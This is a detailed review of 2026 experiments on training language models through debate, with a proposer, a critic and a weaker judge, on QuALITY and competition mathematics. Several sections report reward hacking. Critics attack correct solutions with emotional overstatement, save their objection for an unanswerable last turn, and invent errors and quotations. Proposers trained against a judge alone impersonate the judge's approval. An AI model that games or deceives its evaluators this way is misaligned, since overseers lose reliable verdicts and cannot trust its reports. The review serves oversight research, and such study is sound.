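| Debate: both cases, with replies | 77% |

Accuracy did not reliably rise with the consultant's skill in any of the three versions of consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues explain debate's lead by three things:

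- A case for each answer gives the judge more chances to find strong evidence on one side.
- Reading the cases together lets the judge compare them directly.
- Facing an opponent during training discourages tricks that exploit the judge, since a speech full of bare assertions looks weak beside one with evidence.

Only the effect on tricks comes from training, and Arnesen and colleagues support it with evidence of what the models learned. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before self-play. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and almost everything it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge did, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had learned what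 appealed to one particular judge.

Limiting each side to one speech makes the test cleaner. Without replies, the judge sees the same kind of transcript in debate and double consultancy, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the models were trained. Judge accuracy was equal for the two at the start of training. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant.

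The judge was as accurate after one speech per side as after two, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals changed its decisions. The 2018 argument for debate depends on opponents exposing lies, so the experiment supports debate training but does not confirm that it works for this reason.

### From better verdicts to better answers

More accurate judging gives a model more incentive to choose correct answers. At 77% judge accuracy, a debater defending the correct answer wins 77% of debates against an equally skilled opponent, who wins the other 23%, so a model free to choose its side would win more often with the correct answer. If judge accuracy rises by 4 points, the gap between the two win rates grows by 8 points.

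The missing step is to let the model choose its answer, train it on the judge's verdicts, and check its choices against the answer key. Michael said in 2024 that debate had made supervisors more accurate, but the goal was to train more accurate models. Kenton and colleagues also distinguish their aim, a more accurate proposer, from the earlier aim of a more accurate judge.

Arnesen and colleagues measured something close to proposal accuracy. To sort the questions by difficulty, they asked the version of the debater from before self-play which answer it would rather defend. It chose correctly 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on those questions, and in 65.7% of debates on the questions where the model had chosen wrongly.

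These figures allow a rough estimate of how much training on the judge's verdicts could have raised the model's accuracy. If the model had learned to choose whichever answer the judge favored, it would have corrected 65.7% of its wrong choices (22% of all questions) and abandoned 17.5% of its correct ones (12% of all questions). Its accuracy would have risen from 66% to about 77%.

No one ran that experiment, and the estimate assumes that the judge stays equally accurate while the model learns to choose. On the 23% of questions where the judge favors the wrong answer, the reward would push the model toward that answer. Some of the estimated rise might also be unrelated to debate. The model had learned to defend answers rather than choose them, so 66% may understate what it could already do, and training with any reasonable judge might have brought out that existing ability.

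The conclusion is further limited because the judge could not read the story. Arnesen and colleagues warn that giving debaters more information than the judge may be a poor substitute for having debaters who reason better than the judge, and debate has helped less in tests where the judge sees everything the debaters see.

Two fixed choices also make the judge's task unusually simple, because one is always correct and rejecting the wrong answer means accepting the right one. On an open question, every answer the model proposes may be wrong. Michael pointed out that researchers had hardly studied how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training still improves the model's answers.

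## An open-model experiment on competition mathematics

In 2026, Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau trained a proposer that was free to choose its own answers. According to Kenton and colleagues, who were working on a similar study at the same time, accuracy rose and the critic exploited the judge. The experiment used models that anyone can download, and a run cost a few hundred dollars, so other groups can afford to repeat it.

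Wells and colleagues hope to use debate to train AI systems that do alignment research. They used mathematics as a stand-in because its answers are easy to score, and their main measure was proposal accuracy.

### The game

The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. Wells and colleagues kept only levels 4 and 5 to avoid questions that were too easy. The judge saw the same question as the debaters, whereas in the QuALITY experiments it could not read the story.

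The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about three billion of them for each token. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model. Wells and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Qwen model as judge, because they suspect that AI companies will want their most capable models to judge debates.

Both debaters reason in private before their first turn. The two-turn version has a solution and a critique, and the four-turn version adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic. The critic goes last in both versions, whereas the longer game that Kenton and colleagues tested ends with the proposer's rebuttal.

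Wells and colleagues preferred these games to one in which both debaters propose answers, because a critic assigned to attack the answer guarantees a disagreement. When both debaters proposed answers, they often gave essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about superficial details.

The researchers compared the two debate arms with two baselines, judge-only training and answer-key training. They expected a well-designed debate to perform between these baselines, ideally close to answer-key training.

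### Scale and cost

Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. Each debate provided one training example for the proposer and one for the critic. For each question, the trainer subtracted the mean reward of the eight proposer examples from each one's reward, and did the same for the eight critic examples.

This grouping gives the critic a noisier signal than the proposer. The eight critics respond to eight different solutions, so a critic that is given a wrong one can beat the group's average with an ordinary critique. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by sampling several critiques of the same solution.

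No piece of text, including the private reasoning, could exceed 768 tokens, which is between 500 and 600 words of ordinary English. The four-turn game has six such pieces, so a debate could run to about 4,600 tokens. Wells and colleagues estimated the cost on the assumption that every piece reached the limit:

| | Tokens per debate | Tokens per step | Price per million tokens | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
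| Text the models read | 10,000 | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Text the models write | 4,500 | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Text used for the updates | 8,000 | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

They round the total to about $2.50 per step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps, so running four arms three times each would cost about $3,000. Their published comparison uses a single random seed, with one run of each arm. The results agreed with their other experiments, but they had not yet done a larger analysis. Another seed could change the order of arms with similar final results.

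### Accuracy rose in every arm

Proposal accuracy on held-out questions rose during training in every run, with both judges. With the Llama judge, both debate arms did better than judge-only training and worse than answer-key training, as Wells and colleagues had predicted. With the Qwen judge, there was no clear difference between the arms.

The Qwen judge could already tell correct proposals from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training. Its verdicts were close to those of an answer key, so neither a critic nor any other method could have improved the reward much. The lack of a gap in those runs is therefore weak evidence against debate.

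Wells and colleagues show the results as learning curves and do not state final accuracies in their discussion. The order of the arms with the weak judge is clear, but it is unclear how large debate's lead is or how much of the gap was recovered.

Judge-only training also raised accuracy, even with the Llama judge. Wells and colleagues did not see the later fall in accuracy that Kenton and colleagues found with judge-only training, so their result shows how much the proposer improves but gives little evidence on whether debate prevents a later decline. Accuracy rose in every arm, which also suggests that the proposer could learn something fairly easy from any of the rewards. Some models improve even when the reward carries almost no information.

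Judge accuracy fell even as the proposals became more accurate. In the four-turn game with the Llama judge, it dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. Proposal accuracy can keep rising in these conditions as long as the judge rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones.

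### How the critic learned to win

Wells and colleagues read transcripts to find out why the judge was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotional language, whatever its quality, and the weak judge seemed unable to resist this pressure. For instance, the critic insisted that a solution was incomplete or fell short of a full proof.

In the four-turn game, the critic also learned to hide its objection, agreeing in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct and then declaring it incorrect in its final turn. This likely works because the proposer has no turn left to respond once the critic objects.

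Wells and colleagues trace both habits to the rules of the game, which reward the critic only for a rejection and give it the last word. They expect similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks if the rules stay the same.

The critic's reward becomes a less useful training signal as the proposer improves. If 90% of proposals are correct, the critic mostly practices attacking correct answers and gets few chances to learn to find real errors.

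The evidence that speaking last matters is less direct. The critic spoke last in both versions, so there is no run with the proposer speaking last for comparison. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their own critic succeeded because it could read the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer had to write a solution that would survive any attack. A critic would have this advantage even if the proposer spoke last.

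### Possible repairs

Wells and colleagues suggest two changes to the game. The first is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. If the same weak judge decides whether the proposer has shown this, however, the proposer may learn to dismiss sound criticism as spurious. The second is to have both debaters write their final statements at the same time. This would stop the critic from saving its attack for a turn that no one can answer, but the critic would still have to mislead the judge to win against a correct proposal.

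They also wonder whether a different set of verdicts would help. Their judge chose among three verdicts, and they were unsure that the definitions suited the task. They do not know whether such repairs would produce a sound game or each only expose a subtler problem.

Wells and colleagues note, as the DeepMind team does, that a developer who only wants good proposals might accept a dishonest critic. Yet they think the judge hacking may be their most important finding. Their proposer kept improving, but proposal accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's preliminary runs without a word limit.

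More elaborate rules can also make a game harder to learn. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on prover–estimator debate, a game designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover starts from the claim that a given answer to a QuALITY question is correct and splits it into smaller claims. An estimator assigns each a probability of being true, and the prover picks one to split further, until a stronger model checks the last claim. In the main run, which used the smallest model, the prover's behaviour barely changed, its average reward was mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The larger models did little better. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that a model may fail to learn a game even if its incentives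 are good in theory. But they list small models, shallow debates and noisy checking among their limitations, and they report no accuracy on held-out questions. Since the prover hardly changed, this failure is different from one in which a critic learns to fool the judge.

### Unequal preparation

Wells and colleagues say they were hoping for a positive result. Before training the models, they ran debates with them and adjusted the prompts until the proposer's reward closely tracked its accuracy. They put more work into these adjustments for debate than for judge-only training, and did little to improve the prompt for the Llama judge.

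The difference in prompt tuning affects the one comparison that favours debate. Better prompts could make the debate arm's reward more accurate from the first step, and a proposer trained on that reward would learn faster even if the critic contributed nothing. Tuning both arms' prompts with equal effort would rule out this explanation, as would a second judge-only run with a carefully tuned prompt.

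The debaters' instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, and Wells and colleagues did not test the debaters without it. They think prompts set where training starts, while the rules and rewards determine where it leads, so a prompt's effect may fade over a long run. A run of about 100 steps may be too short for the effect to fade.

The experiment also had no arm with a static critic, so it cannot show whether training the critic helped the proposer or whether a prompted critic would have done as well.

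### A nearly saturated task

Kenton and colleagues object that the starting model had already almost mastered the problems, so training had little left to improve. They believe this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

Published scores support the first part of the objection. Wells and colleagues trained on Tinker, and Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* for that service includes the 2507 release of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. That release scores 96.70% on MATH in *LLaDA2.0* (2025) and 96.54% in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Both scores include problems easier than levels 4 and 5, so the model may do somewhat worse on those two levels alone. Even so, it probably had only a few points left to gain when it could write at length.

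The reason for the cap is less certain. Cost may also have played a part, since each game has six pieces of text and every extra token costs money. Wells and colleagues say it is hard to find problems that are easy to score and still leave room for improvement, because developers have already trained their models on so many of them. They add that a dataset suited to short debates would be a bonus.

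Saturation weakens the evidence from both sets of runs, but to different degrees. With the Qwen judge, the proposer, critic and judge could all handle the problems well, so the debate had almost nothing to correct. The weaker Llama judge left more room for a critic to help, but the critic could solve nearly every problem itself and compare its answer with the proposer's. These conditions favour debate, so the Llama-judge result may not carry over to problems that the critic also finds hard.

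### Learning to fit the token cap

The cap creates another way for accuracy to rise. A model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer will usually score zero, even if its reasoning was sound. It can raise its score by writing more briefly, with no improvement in its mathematics. If every unfinished solution counts as wrong, then:

accuracy under the cap = share of solutions finished × accuracy of the finished solutions

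Suppose a model finishes 80% of its solutions and gets 95% of those right. Its accuracy is 76%. If training raises the share it finishes to 96% and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 91%.

This has also happened in other training experiments. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which about 40% of responses hit at first. Accuracy improved early in training because fewer responses hit the limit. The accuracy of finished responses began to rise only after step 100, and the whole run that Wells and colleagues priced is 100 steps long. In *PAEC* (2026), a study of training on verifiable answers, about a tenth of responses exceeded a limit of 3,072 tokens at the start, and the model gradually adapted to the limit.

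A limit of 768 tokens is much tighter, though the Qwen model normally writes less than a model trained to reason at great length, and it had a separate token limit for its private reasoning. If the private reasoning is cut off halfway, the model may still write a complete solution with a wrong final answer. The share of finished solutions would not reveal this, so an experimenter should record how often the private reasoning and the written solution each hit their limits.

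Learning to finish within the length cap could explain much of the rise that all the arms share. Even a weak judge can see that a solution lacks a final answer, so every reward encourages the proposer to finish.

Learning to finish solutions could also explain part of debate's lead. The Llama judge might accept a solution that breaks off just before the end, and a critic could point out that the answer is missing. The debate arm would then learn to finish its solutions sooner than the judge-only arm. That would be a real benefit of having a critic, but a less interesting one than catching mathematical errors, and a simple program that rejects unfinished solutions could provide it without a critic.

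### Testing the models again without the cap

Testing the models with higher token limits after training would answer this. *GlyphBench* (2026), which trains language models on a set of games, offers a useful method. It tests the original and trained models on the same reasoning problems under several token limits, generating new responses for each limit, and reports how many responses are cut off. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, training reduced that share from 22.55% to 6.54% and the average response length from roughly 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Readers can use these figures to see whether an increase in accuracy came with longer answers or with fewer unfinished ones.

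For the debate experiment, the starting model and the final model from each arm would answer the same held-out problems, first with a limit of 768 tokens per text and then with a limit many times higher. The invented figures below show two possible results at the higher limit, both with the same gain at 768 tokens.

| | Accuracy with the cap | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 78% |
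| Trained model that only learned to be brief | 72% | 78% |
| Trained model that improved at mathematics | 72% | 84% |

Accuracy without the cap could also fall. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) trained a small reasoning model under several token limits. A limit of 8,192 tokens made its answers much shorter and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. With a limit of 4,096, accuracy fell by 7 points on a set of 500 MATH problems and by 9.7 on harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). If the debate-trained model showed a similar loss, it would have learned to stop reasoning too soon.

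MATH is a poor choice for this test because without the cap every model would score close to 97%, and real differences would be hard to see. Harder problems would leave more room for scores to differ. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the same Qwen release scores 77.67% on OlympiadBench and 61.30% on the 2025 AIME, and *LLaDA2.0* reports that it scores 54.00% on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems.

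Comparing the debate-trained proposer with the judge-only one matters more here than comparing either with the starting model. If the debate-trained proposer still did better on hard problems when both had ample room to write, brevity could not explain its lead. If the two scored the same, the critic probably helped only by teaching the proposer to work within 768 tokens.

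## Google DeepMind's experiment with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that debate training raised proposal accuracy and kept the judge's verdicts about as reliable as before, whereas in the open-model experiment the verdicts got worse as the proposals improved. Judge-only training also raised accuracy at first, but then the proposer learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. They chose problems that the starting model often got wrong, so that training had room to raise accuracy.

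### The models and the problems

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that DeepMind had already fine-tuned on example responses played both proposer and critic. The fixed judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, publicly available model. The problems came from a private collection that resembles the AIME. Kenton and colleagues split it randomly into a training half and a validation half, and the accuracies below come from the validation half.

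The researchers had the judge solve the problems itself to check that it was the weaker model. It correctly answered 65.6% of the training half and 66.7% of the validation half. The proposer started slightly below this level and overtook the judge after a little training. "Weaker" therefore refers more to the accuracy each model could reach than to how they compared at the start. A judge that can solve about two thirds of the problems can also check many proposals by working out the answer itself, with or without a critic.

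Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the proposer's final answer was correct and to ignore persuasive language. In the debate arm, they also warned the judge that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. As an exception to judging only the final answer, they told the judge to reject a solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the proposer might invent theorems.

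### Training one turn at a time

For each question in the two-turn game, the trainer randomly picks either the solution or the critique to sample several times. If it picks the solution, the model writes several solutions, and each gets one critique and eight judge votes. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. Only the turn with several versions contributes to the update, so about half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic.

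Each run limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit, and the word limit did not apply to the proposer's solution. Learning to be brief is therefore much less likely to explain higher accuracy here than in the open-model experiment, where every piece of text had to fit into 768 tokens.

The model could also lose reward for poor formatting. A response without a proper private reasoning section scored −1 whatever the judge decided, and a solution without a final answer in the required format received a negative reward.

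Kenton and colleagues ran judge-only training three times, debate training four times and answer-key training once. Three of the debate runs differed in their word limit, and the fourth used a different prompt for the critic. All four debate runs progressed similarly and reached similar peak accuracies, so the researchers combined the runs for each training method.

### Peak accuracy and the gap recovered

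| Training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-only | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Debate | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer-key | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Debate's lead over judge-only training was 2.11 percentage points, or about 21 more correct answers per thousand questions. Answer-key training led judge-only training by 4.67 points, which gives:

gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45

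Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is the higher of the two. They admit that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

The 45% is less precise than the accuracies used to calculate it because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures stayed the same, debate would have recovered 23% of the gap (1.06 ÷ 4.67). If only the answer-key peak were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66% (2.11 ÷ 3.22). The answer-key figure comes from a single run, so another run could easily give a different result.

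The ratio also leaves out how much the proposer gained without any critic. If the proposer's accuracy started at about 66%, training with the judge alone added 6.6 points, debate added 8.7 and training with the answer key added 11.3. On that estimate, training with the judge alone achieved nearly three fifths of the answer key's gain, and debate achieved a little over three quarters.

### After the peak

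Kenton and colleagues consider the small difference in peak accuracy less important than how accuracy changed afterward. In the judge-only arm, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. In the debate arm, accuracy peaked later, partly because the learning rate was lower, but then stayed roughly level for the rest of training.

A developer training on a task without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. The developer sees only the reward, which in the judge-only arm doesn't show that the model is getting worse, so training for too long may undo much of the gain. With debate, the developer can stop at almost any point after the plateau begins and get a similar model.

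The gap recovered compares each arm's peak accuracy, so it misses this advantage. In an invented example, judge-only accuracy falls to 69% by the end of training, while debate is still at 74.7% and answer-key training at 77.3%. Debate then recovers 5.7 of the 8.3 points between judge-only and answer-key training, or 69% of the gap. A developer without an answer key is closer to this situation than to one in which every run stops at its peak.

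The judge's MCC followed the same pattern, falling steadily in the judge-only arm and remaining stable for much longer with debate. Changes in proposal accuracy cannot explain a large fall, because an unchanged judge's MCC barely moves when accuracy is between 65% and 75%. The judge must have been accepting more of the proposer's wrong answers, rejecting more of its correct ones, or both. Since the proposer's reward was rising, the judge must mainly have been accepting more wrong answers.

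A reader can estimate both acceptance rates from the three quantities that Kenton and colleagues plot. Rearranging the formula for MCC gives:

*T* − *F* = MCC × √( *R*(1 − *R*) ÷ (*a*(1 − *a*)) )

*F* = *R* − *a* × (*T* − *F*)

For example, an accuracy of 0.70, a win rate of 0.80 and an MCC of 0.40 would mean the judge accepted about 90% of correct proposals and 56% of wrong ones. The estimate is approximate because the plotted reward also includes formatting penalties.

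In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that judge-only training led to hacking in every setup they tried. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also warns that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge mathematics from a prompt alone.

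### Hacking without a critic

In the judge-only arm, the proposer learned to write with great authority, take unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declare that the problem itself was flawed. Its most common tactic was to add commentary that read as if the judge or an opponent had written it. About 90% of solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's checking became more superficial during the run, and its evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

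In one transcript, the task is to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of the secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is typed before lunch. The proposer reasoned that any selection of the first seven letters could still be in the pile, and that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, giving 2⁷ = 128 orders.

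But letter 9 may already be typed by lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed part of the pile. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be absent, so each selection gives *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one. Summing over all the selections gives 704.

After its wrong answer, the proposer wrote a long passage in which the critic and the judge appeared to approve each step. The real judge then repeated the argument and accepted it. The judge's version put letter 9 last in the typing order, whereas the proposer had put it first, but the judge missed the contradiction.

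### What the critic changed

With a critic present, the proposer did not develop this habit of impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

The critic learned two kinds of attack. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found these critiques convincing. It also complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These complaints rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but sometimes won one or two. That is probably enough for training to keep reinforcing them, since a critique that wins one vote gets a reward of 0.125 while other critiques of the same correct solution get nothing.

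In one transcript, the proposer had to find every *x* for which three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence, and it correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself in the case where the first term is zero. The judge rechecked the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the solution.

The critic's instructions had little lasting effect on its behaviour. In most runs, Kenton and colleagues told it to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and reports only errors that change the answer. It often conceded early in training but hardly ever did by the end. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour. Training rewarded the critic only for rejections, and this outweighed the instruction to be honest.

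The style of the critiques also got worse. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques that mixed specific objections with capital letters, bold type and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. At the 150-word limit, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

In matches between proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training, the proposer improved until about 40% of the way through, around when accuracy levelled off, and the critic improved until about 25%. Neither player went through the cycle of honesty and renewed lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. However, these matches only paired versions close together in training, so they would not show whether a late proposer had forgotten how to answer a very early critic.

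### Two repairs without a critic

Kenton and colleagues also tried to make judge-only training harder to hack. In the first attempt, the judge saw two solutions to the same question and chose the better one. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge notice the faults in a wrong one. But the proposer hacked this judge even faster than the ordinary one, because the judge also chose on grounds other than correctness.

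In the second attempt, the proposer had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length, so the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary judge-only training and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Debate's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from giving the judge something to compare or a tidier text to read.

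The critic may also need to be trained. In preliminary runs, training with a frozen critic did no better than judge-only training. However, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that simulates debate training by repeated sampling, found that a static critic helped about as much as an optimized one.

### Weakening the judge further

The standard judge could solve many of the problems on its own, so it may not have needed the debate much. To make it depend more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words.

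With the weakened judge, judge-only training gave the least stable judge MCC and the lowest proposal accuracy. The two-turn game did better on both measures, and a three-turn game with a rebuttal from the proposer did best. The rebuttal had made no difference in preliminary runs with the standard judge, but with the weakened judge it raised accuracy almost to the level of the two-turn game with the standard judge.

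Extra practice on the opening solution does not explain why a rebuttal helps. In the longer game, the trainer picks one of three turns at random, so only a third of the questions train the opening solution, compared with half in the shorter game. The rebuttal gives the judge more information about the disputed point and also gives the proposer the last word, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

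In the two-turn game, the critic mostly bluffed. It attributed invented quotations to the proposer or falsely accused it of misreading the question, and its valid objections were mainly about copying mistakes. The weakened judge was easy to sway. In the three-turn game, the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge returned to the mathematical details and the opening solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative evidence in favour of longer debates, though they concede that the critiques and rebuttals were not what they had hoped for.

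The judge's MCC started lower in this three-turn game than in the two-turn game with the standard judge, but it declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the MCC declines may matter more for maintaining accuracy than how high it is, and that a low MCC mainly slows learning.

### Proposers with instructions to be wrong

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the error from the judge. At first it followed the instruction, though often clumsily, and accuracy was far below normal. The judge rejected one early solution in which the proposer tested a method, found that it produced no answer, and then answered 1024 anyway. The problem was to find a number whose square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root all round down to different values, but the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2.

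With or without a critic, training brought accuracy back to about the same peak as with the normal prompt. By then the proposer no longer followed its instructions and was solving the problems instead. Kenton and colleagues think this was the easier way to win, because the proposer has nothing to conceal in a correct solution. As in the main experiment, debate then protected the judge better than judge-only training did.

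The researchers also paired the weakened judge with a critic instructed to make it reach the wrong verdict in every case. Training did not correct this critic, which kept inventing arithmetic errors and misleading the judge. This lowered the judge's MCC, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate. Like the open-model experiment, this shows that proposals can improve even when the critic is dishonest.

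Oddly, with the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer with the bad instruction hacked the judge more slowly than the ordinary proposer did. It spent about the first fifth of training learning to disregard the instruction, and by then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain by hacking.

Kenton and colleagues describe the test as mild, because a model can easily learn to ignore an instruction in its prompt when every correct answer earns more reward. A model that learned to deceive in earlier training might be much harder to correct, and they leave that case to future work.

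### Persuasion carries over to new questions

When the researchers trained on a random fifth of the problems, everything happened faster. With the answer key, training accuracy rose quickly, but validation accuracy ended lower than with the full set because the model was overfitting to the training questions. In the judge-only arm, validation accuracy was also worse, but the reward on new questions stayed much closer to the reward on the training questions.

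The same difference appeared, less strongly, with the full set of problems. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning to solve mathematics. Their intuition is that a weakness in the judge, such as a tendency to favor a confident tone, is likely to be present on every question, whereas a technique for counting arrangements helps only on some.

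If they are right, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil training on many others. A small gap between training reward and validation reward, which developers usually take as a sign that a model has learned something general, would also be poor evidence of better answers when the reward comes from a judge, because the proposer may have learned a general way to persuade.

### A critic that knows more than it can convey

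The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, perhaps because the critic couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, or because it couldn't convey what it knew to the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to test both explanations on solutions from a fixed copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the first version, the critic replaced the judge and earned reward for classifying each solution correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well on the validation questions. In the second version, the critic earned reward when the ordinary judge reached the correct verdict after reading the critic's comment, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Progress was slow, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

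The two rewards are on different scales, so the curves cannot be compared point by point. Still, the model could evidently recognize many wrong solutions, and much of that ability was not reflected in the judge's verdicts. This may help explain why debate levels off below answer-key training. It also suggests that a judge better at following criticism would help more than a critic better at finding errors.

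The scoring rule makes the critic's job harder still. Even if the critic shows that one step of a solution is unjustified, the final answer may be correct, in which case the judge is supposed to accept it. The judge can no longer trust the solution, so to be sure, it has to work out the right answer for itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes part of debate's theoretical appeal, which was that a judge could settle a hard question by checking one small disputed point.

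### What limits the result

The gain depends on keeping critiques short, since Kenton and colleagues saw proposal accuracy collapse in preliminary runs without a length limit. They think hacking by the critic is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models. But if critiques are limited to 150 words, the judge may never learn of an error that takes 300 words to explain. A short objection is often enough for competition problems, but it might not be for a long research report.

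The critic's most effective objections were about skipped steps, but the researchers scored only the final answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether debate improved the full solutions or only made the final answers correct more often.

Kenton and colleagues do not know why debate works as well as it does. They hypothesize that a judge that stays reliable lets the proposer learn mathematics for longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to earn reward. They have not established which forms of hacking the critic prevents, why the judge's MCC stays stable, or why accuracy stops short of the answer-key level. Accuracy may fall short partly because the proposer and critic share one set of parameters, so learning to attack solutions could interfere with learning to write them. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory.

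The judge and the debaters also came from the same family of models and probably learned from similar data. This setup resembles a company using last year's model to train this year's, which is how the DeepMind team expects development to proceed. The results are weaker evidence about what would happen if people had to judge a system far more capable than themselves.

### Why the judge held up better here

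The open-model experiment used nearly the same game, but its critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. Critique length is the best-supported explanation for the difference. The open-model critic could write 500 to 600 words per turn, several times DeepMind's highest limit, and DeepMind's critic became dominant when it had no limit. Length cannot fully explain the difference, because proposal accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's unlimited runs but kept rising in the open-model runs.

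The definition of a win may also matter. The open-model critic succeeded by insisting that solutions were incomplete or not full proofs. DeepMind instructed its judge to consider only the final answer, so the same complaint should have had less effect. The open-model judge also chose among three verdicts instead of two.

A stronger judge seems to help but does not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B quickly became unreliable as a judge, and so did DeepMind's judge once the researchers removed its reasoning, even with short critiques. The strong Qwen judge was almost perfect at the start, but it too rejected more correct solutions as training went on.

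Kenton and colleagues put more emphasis on the difficulty of the problems. About a quarter of the model's proposed answers were still wrong when accuracy peaked, so the critic regularly had real errors to practise on. This explanation is hard to assess because the token cap in the open-model experiment may have kept the error rate there higher than the uncapped scores suggest.

The critic's last word is a less likely cause, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's two-turn game and the standard judge could handle that. Speaking last may still have made the problem worse in the four-turn open-model game, where the critic could hold back its criticism until the final turn.

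The results of the judge-only arms also differed, with accuracy declining in DeepMind's experiment but not in the open-model team's. The open-model run may have been too short for a decline to appear. DeepMind reports progress as a percentage of the run, so the number of steps before its decline is unknown. The effect of critique length would be easier to test. Repeating the open-model game with a limit of 100 words per critique would cost about $250 per run, and if the judge still began rejecting correct solutions, length could not be the main cause.

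## Does the critic need training? A test by repeated sampling

Training a critic takes computing time, and in both training experiments of 2026 the critic learned to attack correct solutions. A static critic, which follows a prompt and never learns, would save that time. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tested whether it helps the proposer as much as a trained critic does.

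Instead of training a model, they sampled many solutions and critiques from it and calculated which ones each player would select to get the best score from the judge. Khan and colleagues had used a simpler form of best-of-N on debaters with assigned answers. Here the proposer writes its own solution, and the main measure is proposal accuracy.

### A tree for each question

For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions and the critic writes 50 critiques of each one. In the longest version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to every critique. The judge reads each path through this tree, such as one solution with one critique and one rebuttal, and says in a single word, yes or no, whether the solution is correct. The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words:

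judge's score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

These scores can differ by small amounts. If the judge voted five times instead, many solutions would tie at five votes out of five, leaving no best one to pick.

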